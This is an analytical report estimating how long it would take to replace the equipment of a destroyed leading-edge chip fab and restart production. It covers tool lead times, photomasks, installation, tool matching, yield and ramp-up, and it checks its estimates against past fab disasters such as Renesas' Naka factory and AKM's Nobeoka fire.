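Deposition and etch tools are probably the largest group of tools in the fab. An advanced logic wafer goes through 600 to 1,000 or more process steps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demand, lead times soar for 300mm equipment* (2021), and many of them add a film or remove part of one. Chemical vapour deposition grows films from gases, while atomic layer deposition adds one layer of material at a time. Reactive-ion etching removes material continuously, and atomic layer etching removes it in tiny, controlled amounts.

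Several firms compete in this market, but the owner often can't switch between them, because engineers develop each process step on a particular tool and would have to develop and qualify it again on another maker's machine. Some steps have only one supplier. According to Envalith, Tokyo Electron has the whole market for a sideways etch used in gate-all-around transistors, the design used in 2 nm chips. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Piotech can deliver in nine or ten months, according to TrendForce, but saving two or three months wouldn't justify redeveloping a process for their machines.

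Toolmakers can build these tools quickly when they have the parts. In 2021 a Tokyo Electron executive told Semiconductor Engineering that tools took about three months from order to shipment, and that assembly took much less. Parts are now the bigger problem, and an executive at a deposition toolmaker said those that used to arrive in four months now take ten, according to 东方财富网's *供应严重短缺！韩国半导体零部件交货周期拉长 有设备商或要等40个月* (2026). TrendForce reports lead times of up to 24 months for imported radio-frequency power supplies, which feed the plasma in many etch and deposition tools.

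The longest reported wait is 40 months (Wang, 2026, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*). This figure seems to come from one maker of laser-processing tools that buys key parts from Japan, so it is weak evidence about the wait for a typical tool. That company offered to pay extra for faster delivery, but its supplier replied that it didn't have the capacity.

### Implantation, cleaning and inspection

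Only a handful of firms make ion implanters, and the biggest is Applied Materials, which owns Varian. In July 2021, the wait for a Varian implanter was about ten months, among the shortest TheElec found. A fab needs far fewer implanters than etchers, so the whole set could arrive soon after the first one.

Cleaning tools wash off particles and chemical residue between steps. More companies supply them, including some in Korea. One Korean maker of chip equipment told the trade press that some of its waits had grown from three or four months to six or eight. Cleaning tools are therefore unlikely to determine how long re-equipping takes, unless the owner insists on models from a supplier with a longer wait.

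KLA, which dominates the market for inspection and measurement tools, normally aims to deliver in six months. Its wait had grown to seven or eight months by early 2021, and its overlay tools took 14 months by that July. Another maker, Onto, told Semiconductor Engineering that it starts building tools based on its forecasts, before it receives a purchase order. This keeps waits short for customers who plan ahead, but forecasts don't include orders to replace a destroyed fab's tools.

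A shortage of inspection tools may do less harm than a shortage of scanners. Fabs usually measure only a sample of their wafers, so the owner could restart with some of its inspection tools and measure fewer wafers. It would find faults later and probably lose yield, which matters most just after a restart.

### Photomasks

A fab that lost its photomasks would have to make new ones before it could print anything, even if all its scanners survived. The chip's designer sends the fab a file describing each layer, and a mask shop writes each layer's pattern onto a blank plate. For EUV, the plate has a reflective coating under the pattern, of the same kind as the coating on the scanner's mirrors.

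The design data should survive the loss of a fab. The chip's designer keeps its own files, normally somewhere else. The fab's version is harder to replace because its engineers have altered the shapes to correct for distortions in printing. Chipmakers don't publish where they store backups of this corrected data, but a large company is unlikely to keep the only copy in the fab. If it did, engineers could recalculate the corrections from the designer's files, which would take time and a lot of computing.

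How long the masks take depends on how many products the fab made. EUV masks need a multi-beam writer, which draws with many electron beams at once, so the writing time doesn't depend on how complicated the pattern is. Assuming 12 hours per mask, one writer would take ten days to write the 20 EUV masks for one chip design. If the fab made 50 designs, it would need 1,000 EUV masks, which would keep ten writers busy for 50 days. Each mask also needs etching, cleaning, inspection and often repair, so a reasonable guess is one or two months for the first design and three or four months for all 50. The owner could have the masks for the most important products made first.

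These times overlap with the wait for scanners, so masks wouldn't delay a fab that had lost its other equipment. If little else was damaged, masks could determine when the fab restarts. Some may already exist elsewhere, because a product made in two fabs needs a set in each.

If the mask shop was also lost, its replacement tools could take as long to arrive as EUV scanners. In 2021 the waits for a multi-beam writer from IMS Nanofabrication and for Lasertec's EUV mask inspection system were 12 to 18 months, according to Semiconductor Engineering. NuFlare was then still developing a rival writer. While it waited, the owner could buy masks for older scanners from commercial mask makers, but it would have to rely on its other mask shops for EUV masks. In 2021 only the leading chipmakers, such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC, made EUV masks, and a company might hesitate to give a competitor its newest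 designs.

### One supplier and a long wait are different problems

The number of suppliers is a poor guide to the wait. In July 2021, chipmakers waited longer for ASML's ArF scanners, which include immersion machines, than for its EUV scanners, although Nikon also made ArF scanners. That year, Lasertec took 12 to 18 months to deliver its EUV mask inspection system but three to six months for its optical inspection systems. Deposition tools now take 12 months to arrive, even though several companies make them.

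The share of the world's yearly output that the owner needs matters more, and a rough calculation suggests it is much larger for EUV scanners than for the other tools. SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, expects chipmaking equipment sales of $165.9 billion in 2026. Taking out EUV scanners leaves about $150 billion, which includes some equipment for packaging and testing chips. If the reference fab's other tools cost $25 billion, about four times as much as its EUV scanners (again an assumption), replacing them would take two months of world output, compared with five and a half months of ASML's output for the EUV scanners.

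Having only one supplier matters most when that supplier has a problem, because the fab's owner can't buy the machine elsewhere. A market in used machines is also more likely when there are several suppliers. In 2021 used tools had shorter waits than new ones, and chipmakers paid about 20% more for them than a year earlier, according to TheElec. Used tools could fill some gaps in a leading-edge fab, at least for the less demanding steps.

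### How the answer changes with the size of the loss

The table gives the months from the loss to the last delivery, using the EUV delivery times already worked out. In every row for a whole fab, the owner gets a quarter of ASML's EUV output.

| Loss and way of buying | EUV scanners | Immersion scanners | Other tools | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 EUV scanners only | 16 | – | – | EUV |
| Whole fab, a quarter of every maker's output | 16 | 11 | 8 | EUV |
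| Whole fab, ordinary 2026 queue for the rest | 16 | 18 | 18 | Everything but EUV |
| Whole fab, 2022 queue for the rest | 16 | 36 | 30 | Immersion |
| Five fabs, half of every maker's output | 35 | 25 | 20 | EUV |

The rows with a queue assume that the owner waits its turn and then receives everything over six months. The wait is 12 months in the 2026 row. In the 2022 row, it is 30 months for immersion scanners, which TrendForce named as the scarcest type, and 24 months for the rest.

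The most uncertain assumption is that the owner could get a quarter of every toolmaker's output, though this is plausible for the largest chipmakers. 陳 gives TSMC's capital spending for 2026 as $60 billion to $64 billion, and if two-thirds of that goes on equipment, TSMC is buying about a quarter of the world's total. Such a company could redirect its own orders, as it could with EUV scanners, but a smaller owner would have few to redirect. For the reference fab, the other tools would take longer to arrive than the EUV scanners if the owner got less than about an eighth of their output. If five fabs were destroyed, the threshold would be about 29%, because the victims would need much more equipment.

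Paying extra might help an owner move up the queue. Applied Materials now writes fees for expedited delivery into its contracts, according to Toyo Keizai's *米アプライド･マテリアルズの最新決算が映す｢AI半導体の供給逼迫｣* (2026). But its largest customers give it forecasts for the next eight quarters, so it has probably planned much of its production around them. Nam's *Applied Materials strives to cooperate with chipmakers to shorten equipment lead time* (2026) quotes the head of the company's Korean business as saying that its ability to respond to demand was limited in the short term and would be much better in two or three years. That would be too late for most of the tools the reference fab needs.

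The cause of a shortage matters as well as its length. In 2021 and 2022, toolmakers couldn't get enough lenses, valves, pumps and electronic modules, as Taiwan News reported. They also ran short of chips for their own machines, and border controls slowed shipping. Today's waits come mainly from chipmakers building so many fabs for AI. Applied Materials expects demand for wafer-fab equipment to rise by more than 30% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). A 12-month wait in 2026 is less of an obstacle than one in 2021, because toolmakers are shipping record amounts of equipment that they could redirect to a destroyed fab.

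Published waits can also overstate the delay for chipmakers that plan ahead. When TrendForce forecast waits of 18 to 30 months in 2022, it expected them to delay chipmakers' expansion plans by only two to nine months, presumably because the chipmakers had placed many orders early. The owner of a destroyed fab would not have ordered replacements in advance.

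## Adding construction, installation and qualification

After a tool arrives, engineers have to assemble, connect and test it, and show that it gives the same results as the tools around it. The fab can then run wafers through the whole process, which takes months even if nothing goes wrong. If the building survived, a reasonable estimate is ten months from the arrival of the first complete set of tools to the first good wafers. If the building is gone, construction takes another 15 to 24 months, but the owner can do much of it while waiting for tools.

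### The building and its utilities

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it takes two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to ramp it up. His estimate for building is longer than SIA's 18 to 24 months, perhaps because it includes some tool installation.

*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) divides TSMC's construction work into three phases. Contractors first build the shell (the foundations, steel frame and outer walls). They then install the clean room and the systems that supply power, cooling, gases and chemicals. Finally, in tool hookup, they connect each machine to those systems. If the tools were destroyed but the building survived, the owner would have to repeat all of the tool hookup and repair any damage to the supply systems.

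That damage may be easy to underestimate, because much of a scanner sits outside the clean room. Intel says that at Fab 34, its plant in Ireland, the laser is on the floor directly below the clean room, and the vacuum pumps and power cabinets are in the utility level. Even if a clean room looks intact, it can't take a scanner until those lower floors work. Intel needed 18 months of design and construction to get Fab 34 ready for its first EUV scanner. A rebuild could reuse the drawings, which would save most of the design work but not the construction.

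The owner also has to test the utilities before using them to process wafers. At TSMC's Arizona site, an outage at a gas plant run by the supplier Linde sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars, according to Patel and colleagues. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, although TSMC hasn't said how much of the drop the gas caused.

### From arrival to production use

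A scanner arrives as modules in crates. A crew moves them into the clean room, joins them, and connects them to the laser below and to power, cooling and gas. The crew then pumps out the air and produces the first EUV light. Calibration and test exposures follow. In acceptance testing, the customer then checks that the machine meets its contract specifications for accuracy and speed under fab-like conditions, according to Bits&Chips.

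Nobody publishes typical times for all of this, but four cases cover parts of it.

| Scanner | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, first Low-NA | Delivery, December 2024 | First exposure, 1 April 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| Intel in Oregon, first High-NA | Start of assembly | End of assembly, April 2024 | Just under 5 months |
| Intel, first production High-NA | Shipment, perhaps July 2025 | Acceptance, December 2025 | About 5 months |
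| Intel Fab 34, first Low-NA | First light, December 2022 | High-volume production, September 2023 | 9 months |

Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, is building a fab in Hokkaido. Its chief executive said nobody had ever completed an exposure so soon after delivery, according to TrendForce, so most installations presumably take longer. The first exposure also comes before acceptance.

The High-NA cases probably overstate the time for a Low-NA machine. Braun's *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months* describes the first machine of its kind, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reports that the job took 250 crates and 250 engineers. The third row is also uncertain because Intel's machine may have shipped after July 2025. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) said the machine that had shipped by then was almost certainly Intel's, but Bits&Chips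 later reported that SK Hynix was the first to start installing that model. If Intel's machine did ship later, it passed its tests in less than five months.

Four months from arrival to acceptance seems a fair assumption for a Low-NA scanner, with a range of three to six. Intel (2023) announced volume production on 29 September 2023, nine months after first light, but that time included bringing a new process to a new factory. With a known process, two months might be enough to match the scanner to the others and qualify the layers it prints, so it would enter production about six months after it arrived.

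heise online says that it takes more than a year from the delivery of a lithography system until chips from a new production line reach the shops. That is consistent with six months to bring the scanner into production, about four for the wafers, and a few more for packaging, testing and shipping.

New scanner models take longer to qualify. Fouquet said in January 2025 that a new scanner platform typically needs 12 to 18 months after the first production tools ship to show that it is mature (van Gerven, 2025, *Shipment of ASML's high-NA tools to start "within a few months"*). In February 2026, van Gerven expected chipmakers to need two to three more years to bring High-NA into volume production (2026, *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*), but Intel was using it for some Panther Lake layers within the year. A fab that replaces its scanners with the same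 model avoids this delay. A fab that accepts the new NXE:3800F to get machines sooner might still face some of it, even though ASML designed that model to work alongside the NXE:3800E.

The owner could save a few weeks by accepting less testing. In 2023, ASML's customers agreed to a reduced acceptance procedure for immersion scanners sent by fast shipment, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023).

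Installation also needs people, and more than 100 ASML staff worked on Fab 34's first scanner. If the reference fab received 21 machines a year, a quarter of ASML's planned 2027 output, and each took four months to install, about seven installations would be in progress at any time. ASML would have about 28 in progress worldwide, so it should already have enough installers and could send them wherever the machines went.

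Contractors for the other tools may be harder to find. If 1,300 tools arrived over eight months and each took two months to connect and test, contractors would be working on about 325 at once.

### Matching the tools

An accepted tool meets its own specification, but it must also match the fab's other tools. Every scanner has its own small distortions, so if a different scanner printed the layer below, the two layers can be too far out of alignment even when each machine is accurate enough. ASML allows an alignment error of up to 1.1 nm between two NXE:3600Ds, and ASML (2023) reports best results of 0.6 to 0.8 nm.

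Matching 30 scanners pair by pair would take 435 comparisons, so engineers compare each scanner with a common reference. They normally compare a new scanner with machines they already trust, but a destroyed fab has none left and would need wafers from a sister fab as the reference. An owner with only one fab for that process would have to build up a new reference, and might find that some old recipes no longer gave quite the same result.

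Until the scanners match, the fab can send each wafer back to the same scanner for all its critical layers. Each wafer then has to wait for its own scanner even when others are idle, which is tolerable for the first few thousand wafers but inefficient at 100,000 a month.

Etchers and deposition tools need the same treatment. A single tool often has several chambers, and engineers have to adjust each one until they all remove or add the same amount of material. They can do this on many tools at once, so the time depends more on the number of experienced engineers than on the number of tools. Two months for the first complete set is an assumption.

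### How long a wafer spends in the fab

Once every type of tool works, the first wafers still take 14 to 20 weeks to pass through an advanced process. Very little of that time is spent on exposure, since a scanner running at 230 wafers an hour exposes a standard batch of 25 in under seven minutes. A 1,000-step process that takes 16 weeks averages 2.7 hours per step. Some steps, such as heating wafers in a furnace, do take hours, but wafers spend much of the remaining time waiting.

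Kingman's formula, another result from queueing theory, shows how waiting depends on how busy a machine is:

average wait ≈ variability × processing time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the time the machine is busy, and the variability factor is about 1 when wafers arrive and finish at irregular times. With a factor of 1, a batch waits nine times its processing time if the machine is busy 90% of the time, but only one times its processing time if the machine is busy 50% of the time. The formula is for a single machine. Waits are shorter where several machines can do the same job, but they still rise steeply as a fab gets busier.

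The first wafers in a rebuilt fab would meet almost no queues. But if the fab had only one working tool of some types, a breakdown in any of those would stop the line, and engineers would keep pausing wafers to measure them. A few priority batches might take only ten weeks, but the usual 14 to 20 weeks is a safer assumption.

TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, provides an indirect check on the wafer and packaging times. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the fourth quarter of 2025, but its published sales breakdown for the following quarter shows no 2 nm revenue. The process accounted for 3% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The gap of three to nine months between the start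 of production and the first visible sales is about what wafer time plus packaging would produce. TSMC's inventory, equal to 87 days of sales at cost in the second quarter, is weaker evidence because it includes raw materials and older processes.

The long time it takes to process a wafer also slows down troubleshooting. If a fault in an early layer shows up only in the final electrical test, engineers need another 14 to 20 weeks to see whether a fix worked, so they can try only about three such fixes a year. They can get results sooner by running only part of the process, or by bringing in half-finished wafers from a sister fab to test the later steps before the earlier ones work.

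### Yield, customer approval and the ramp

A simple model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of 100 mm² chips work, but only 45% of 800 mm² chips. At 0.3 defects, the figures fall to 74% and 9%. Chipmakers can sell more of their large chips than this, because they can switch off the faulty parts. Still, a newly restarted fab will have more defects than usual, so its production of phone processors could recover much sooner than its production of the largest AI chips.

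The best evidence that a rebuilt fab could start with good yield comes from TSMC's Arizona site. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that the process had already been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, and that most of the early Arizona chips were around 100 mm², while the Taiwanese fabs were also making Nvidia chips of nearly 800 mm². By the formula above, that difference in size could easily account for a four-point lead. The figure is therefore good evidence that TSMC can move a mature process to new tools without losing much yield, but not that the new fab was better.

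Customers then have to approve the chips. The usual reliability test runs samples hot and at raised voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and typically uses chips from three separate batches. Two to three months seems a reasonable allowance for this test, packaging and the customer's own tests. In the meantime, the owner can keep starting wafers, at the risk of having to scrap them if the chips fail. In a severe shortage, many customers would probably share that risk, but carmakers and makers of medical devices are more likely to insist on the full procedure.

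Wei's estimate of one to two years for the ramp is for new fabs, which usually receive their tools in stages and are often still improving the process. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that by December 2026, about two years after volume production began, the first Arizona fab was supplying Apple with 100 million chips a year. If those chips measure about 100 mm² and 90% of them work, making them takes about 15,000 wafers a month. Even with other customers' wafers added, that is far below the reference fab's 100,000 a month, so a full-size rebuild would have to install and match several times as many tools.

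### Three new sites

Recent fabs in Arizona, Kumamoto and Hokkaido show how long the whole sequence takes on a new site.

| Fab | Construction began | Tools or building ready | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | First tools, December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | – | Tools arriving, October 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | Building opened, February 2024 | End of 2024 |
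| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | By October 2025 | – | 2028 (planned) |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | September 2023 | First EUV scanner, December 2024 | 2027 (planned) |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, with 20 months of construction before the first tools arrived and another two years before production began. In 2023 TSMC said it didn't have enough skilled workers there to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan and delayed the planned start of production from 2024 to 2025, but production began in late 2024.

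The second Arizona fab should take nine to eleven months to go from first tools to volume production, compared with two years for the first fab. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that tools would start moving in during the fourth quarter. They were arriving by mid-October, and TSMC expects volume production slightly earlier than planned, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. A little over a year of the first fab's schedule therefore probably went on things a rebuild wouldn't repeat, such as hiring and training a first workforce and finding local contractors. The comparison is rough, since the second fab's production date is still a plan and a fab can begin volume production with only some of its tools.

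TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan, took 32 months to build its first fab and start volume production. Patel and colleagues date the start of production to 2025, but Futu's (2025) transcript of a TSMC earnings call puts it at the end of 2024. TSMC had run the fab's 28 nm and 16 nm processes for years, so almost none of the 32 months was process development. This makes Kumamoto a good guide to rebuilding a fab from the ground up. An owner would save some hiring time but would also have to install EUV scanners, which the Kumamoto fab does not use.

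Construction of the second Kumamoto fab had begun by October 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), and TSMC now plans to make 3 nm chips there in 2028. Counting from October 2025, that would take 27 to 38 months, about as long as the first fab took.

By contrast, Rapidus received its first EUV scanner only 15 months after starting construction and had made its first 2 nm test chips about seven months later, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*. It doesn't expect series production until 2027. Most of the roughly two years in between goes to finishing a process the company has never run in volume and finding customers to design chips for it, and the owner of a destroyed fab would skip nearly all of that. But the early months were quick partly because Rapidus was equipping a pilot line of just over 200 machines.

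The closest match to a rebuild may be an additional 3 nm fab planned for Tainan, Taiwan, where TSMC already makes 3 nm chips and has the process, staff and suppliers in place. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported in October that TSMC plans to start production at the new fab in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the report. TSMC may have begun work on the building before October, in which case the true time is longer.

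### Why a rebuild could be faster or slower

The owner of a destroyed fab would save the most time by already having a working process. In July Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. In April he said that building and ramping take three to five years, which leaves about two years for development. That figure is approximate because the stages overlap.

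The fab's owner would also have the floor plans, the tool list and the settings for each step, unless it had kept the only copies on site. Before Fab 34 opened, Intel sent some of its Irish staff to its development fab in Oregon to learn the new process, which surviving staff wouldn't need to do. Permits should take less time too, because the site already has land, power and water connections. Patel and colleagues say that American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, some of which have legal time limits. A government that wanted the fab back could waive most permits.

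A destroyed site needs work that a new one doesn't before rebuilding can start. Crews have to make leaking gases and chemicals safe, and engineers have to decide whether the structure is sound. Investigators may also want the scene left undisturbed. The clean room then has to be made almost free of dust again. Depending on the damage, all this could take anywhere from a few weeks to half a year. Recoveries from past fires and earthquakes are better evidence about repairs than the construction of new fabs.

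Losing people could add more delay than any of this. TSMC's first American fab, WaferTech, founded in 1996, took four years to operate normally, according to Patel and colleagues, even though it had money, tools and a parent company that knew how to make chips. If the attack killed or injured experienced engineers, or drove them to leave the region, the owner would have to take staff from its other fabs, which might reduce output there. Foreign toolmakers might not send installers to a place that could be attacked again.

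The rebuild would also compete for builders. Observer reports that TSMC has nearly 20 factories in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. An owner with that many projects could pause one and move its contractors to the damaged site, much as it could redirect its scanners, but the paused fab would open later. In the larger case, five fabs would need the same contractors at once. A TSMC executive quoted by Patel and colleagues said that the company can get anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan's science parks. This would help a rebuild on the same site unless nearby suppliers had been hit too.

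### Which steps can overlap

| Step | Time | Basis | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and decontaminating the site | 1 to 6 months | Assumption | Nothing |
| New shell, clean room and utilities | 15 to 24 months | New fabs, SIA | A cleared site |
| Installing and accepting an EUV scanner | 3 to 6 months | Rapidus, Intel | A working clean room and utilities |
| Installing and accepting another tool | 1 to 3 months | Assumption | A working clean room and utilities |
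| Matching tools and qualifying steps | 1 to 2 months | Assumption | Accepted tools |
| First wafers through the process | 14 to 20 weeks | Industry figures | One tool of every type |
| Customer approval | 2 to 3 months | 1,000-hour test, packaging | First good wafers |
| Ramp | 1 to 2 years | TSMC | First wafers, then more tools |

Getting the first good wafers requires installation, matching and a wafer run, one after another. These take an estimated four, two and four months, or ten in total. That is close to the nine to eleven months planned for the second Arizona fab and the ten months between the opening of the Kumamoto building and volume production there. The agreement is partly luck, because volume production comes later than the first good wafers, and TSMC had probably installed some of its tools in Kumamoto before the opening.

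Most of the other steps can run in parallel. Engineers can install the twentieth scanner while the first is printing wafers, so the fab gains capacity about six months after each scanner arrives. It therefore reaches full wafer starts about six months after the last delivery, and finished wafers follow about four months later. A fab that receives its scanners over 16 months does most of its one- to two-year ramp during that time, so adding the whole ramp to the last delivery date would count much of it twice.

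Losing the building can create a backlog of scanners to install. Suppose construction takes 20 months and all 30 scanners arrive within 16. None can be installed until the clean room is ready, and by then all 30 are waiting. If the owner has enough space and people to install ten at a time, the work takes three rounds of four months, or a year. With steady deliveries to an intact building, it would have finished four months after the last scanner arrived. The owner could finish the clean room in sections and start installing in the first while contractors work on the rest, or let other chipmakers have the early scanners in exchange for later ones.

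## Checking the estimate against past fab losses

Nobody has had to replace every tool in a leading-edge fab, so no past case can test the whole estimate. But earthquakes, fires and attacks have stopped production at many fabs, nearly all of them older, and those recoveries can test some of the steps. Production resumed within days or weeks where the tools survived and only needed adjusting, and usually after one to seven months where a fab lost some tools or part of a building. One plant lost nearly everything in a fire, and 16 months later its owner still hadn't decided whether to rebuild it.

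### Three disasters at one factory

The most useful comparison is Naka, a Japanese factory where Renesas makes chips for cars. Naka has had three disasters since 2011, two of them five weeks apart.

On 13 February 2021 an earthquake stopped the factory. Engineers checked the clean room for two days and began restarting production on 16 February, and the factory reached full capacity on 21 February, according to the trade news site SemiMedia.

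On 19 March, a fire broke out in a machine that plates wafers with copper. Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021) reported that the fire burned 600 square metres, about 5% of the clean room on that floor, and 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building. By 30 March, engineers had inspected most of the other machines on the floor, and Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) raised the number of affected machines to 23.

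Up to 1,600 outside workers a day helped with the repairs, and the clean room was running again on 9 April, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). Production restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire, at just under 10% of capacity. Output reached 88% of capacity by the end of May and 100% on 24 June, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021) and *UPDATE 10* (2021). The factory took 97 days to recover from losing about 4% of its machines, compared with eight days after an earlier earthquake.

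The factory's slow start shows how much the scarcest type of tool matters. In April it still had about 96% of its machines but ran at less than a tenth of capacity. A shortage of plating machines doesn't fully explain this, because four of the seven copper plating machines survived and could have supported more than half of normal output. Either another step must have had a much worse shortage of tools, or engineers must have still been requalifying machines that the fire hadn't burned.

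Replacements arrived unusually fast. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) says that 17 of the 23 machines would arrive within April, when the average wait for a new tool was rising towards 14 months. Renesas didn't need to replace four of the others straight away, because the new machines were faster than the old ones. Toolmakers had good reason to help, as carmakers were already short of chips. Renesas thanked its customers as well as its suppliers for their assistance.

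This is good evidence that toolmakers will let the victim of a disaster jump the queue, but only for a small order. If replacing the reference fab's 1,300 or so other tools would take two months of world output, replacing 23 would take about one day of it. Other customers would hardly notice a one-day delay, unlike a two-month one.

Naka's recovery is also a rough check on installation times. The last replacement tool, a machine that polishes wafers flat between layers, arrived on 27 May, and the factory was at full capacity four weeks later. The estimate allows one to three months to install a tool other than a scanner and another month or two to match it. Those times may be too long for a tool joining a working line, though not for one in an empty fab.

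Shipments took longer to recover than capacity. Renesas expected them to return to normal around the third week of July, four months after the fire. They would have taken longer after a total loss, because in this fire about three-quarters of the unfinished wafers survived and the factory could complete them.

Ten years earlier, the Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 damaged much more of the same factory. As many as 2,500 people a day worked on the repairs, many of them sent by customers. Renesas restarted part of Naka's production on 1 June, after 82 days, and expected supply to reach its earlier level by the end of September. That recovery would take more than six months, about twice as long as recovery from the fire.

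### Earthquakes in Taiwan and Japan

The April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, the island's strongest in 25 years, is the only case here that involved EUV scanners. TSMC said that more than 70% of its equipment was working again within ten hours and that none of its EUV scanners was damaged. It later told investors that all its fabs had recovered by the end of the third day. It scrapped some wafers and put the loss at about NT$3 billion, or roughly $90 million. Since no scanner needed replacing, the case is evidence only about recalibration.

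TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, had a similar experience after an earthquake on 28 July 2026. Its utilities were working normally a day later, but engineers still had to inspect and calibrate the tools (Chen, *TSMC*, 2026). TSMC sent engineers from Taiwan to help (명, *다시 뛰기 시작하는 日구마모토… 반도체 정상화 속도*, 2026). Output was back to its earlier level by 3 August (Toyo Keizai, *震度7の熊本地震の揺れで示された半導体産業の耐震力*, 2026), and the next day Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) included TSMC's confirmation.

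Sony makes image sensors nearby, and its two recoveries are easier to compare because they were at the same plant. After the earthquakes of April 2016, people said they could see the sky from inside the clean room. Sony restarted wafer processing in the less damaged part of the building after about five weeks and took three and a half months to recover fully. After the 2026 earthquake, it restarted after a week. PetaPixel's *Sony's Sensor Factory Is Back to Full Operation After Major Earthquake* (2026) reported on 21 August that the plant was back to normal, and suggested that it recovered quickly because neither the machinery nor the building was damaged.

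Better preparation may explain part of the difference, but the 2016 earthquake was also more severe for the plant. 명 cites a Japanese newspaper's explanation that in 2016 the epicentre was close to the main chip factories and two very strong shocks hit them. In 2026 the epicentre was farther away and no large aftershock followed.

Toyo Keizai raises a problem that would matter more in an attack on several fabs. In 2026, TSMC and Sony needed help from the same toolmakers at once, and few engineers specialise in lithography. Checking even one scanner takes them time, so the toolmaker has to decide which fab to visit first. An attack on several fabs would probably leave some scanners damaged or merely out of alignment, and the same specialists would have to service those and install new ones. ASML may have enough people to install its normal output but not enough to do both jobs.

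A disaster can also affect toolmakers. The 2026 earthquake halted Tokyo Electron's development and production sites in the area until 3 August, according to TrendForce's *Kumamoto Fab Restart Update* (2026). The company found no major damage, so the halt lasted less than a week.

Toshiba (2025) describes three recoveries at its Japanese chip plants in unusual detail:

- **Iwate, 2011.** The Tohoku earthquake brought down ceilings and walls and damaged many tools. The plant took 80 days to return to its former operating rate, and Toshiba closed an old line for smaller wafers instead of repairing it.
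- **Oita, 2022.** Utilities were back within a day and most tools within about two weeks. The plant then waited for replacement quartz parts for its furnaces, and needed 36 days in all.
- **Kaga, 2024.** Repairing exhaust ducts took 21 days, and engineers couldn't start on the tools until they had finished. Full recovery took 35 days.

The last two plants took almost the same time to recover, but for different reasons, which shows why it helps to find the critical path before speeding up repairs. More people repairing ducts could have shortened Kaga's recovery by up to three weeks, but would not have shortened Oita's. Few workers were available at Kaga, however, because the earthquake struck on New Year's Day.

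Toshiba credits its preparations for some of the improvement since 2011. After Oita, for example, it stocked more spare parts and built a shared database of them, because engineers there had lost time checking whether parts from other plants would fit. But the shaking was also much weaker in the later earthquakes. Peak ground acceleration at Iwate was about 84% of gravity, compared with 31% at Oita and 35% at Kaga, so it is hard to say how much of the 45-day improvement came from preparation.

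### The fires at Wuxi and Nobeoka

SK Hynix's memory plant in Wuxi, China, is the closest match in size to the reference fab. It processed roughly 130,000 wafers a month and made about half of the company's DRAM. A fire on 4 September 2013 damaged one of its two clean rooms. The company restarted the other on 7 September and expected full output in November, so the fire reduced production for two to three months. Measured by first wafers, the plant recovered in three days because the separate clean room protected half its output, but the damaged half took months.

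The closest case to a total loss was a fire at the Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM) fab in Nobeoka, southern Japan, which made chips for audio equipment. The fire broke out on 20 October 2020 and burned for three days. Part of the building collapsed on the second day, according to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant* (2021), and AKM began removing debris only in mid-April 2021. That was around the time AKM had first expected the fab to reopen, since its early forecast was about six months, according to the audio trade site Strata-gee.

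In February 2022, AKM told Strata-gee that it hadn't decided whether to rebuild. AKM made a similar statement in Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020*, adding that workers were still dismantling the plant and removing debris, and that it had moved its staff to other jobs. AKM doesn't seem to have announced a rebuild since.

AKM's experience suggests that the estimate allows too little time for clearing a badly damaged site. It assumes one to six months, but at Nobeoka nearly six months passed before the work began, because the police and fire department first had to agree to it. If a building has partly collapsed, 18 months would be a safer upper limit. With another 15 to 24 months for construction, the new clean room would be finished 33 to 42 months after the loss, more than a year after the last of the reference fab's scanners would ship in the central case. An owner with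 enough land could avoid much of this delay by building on another plot.

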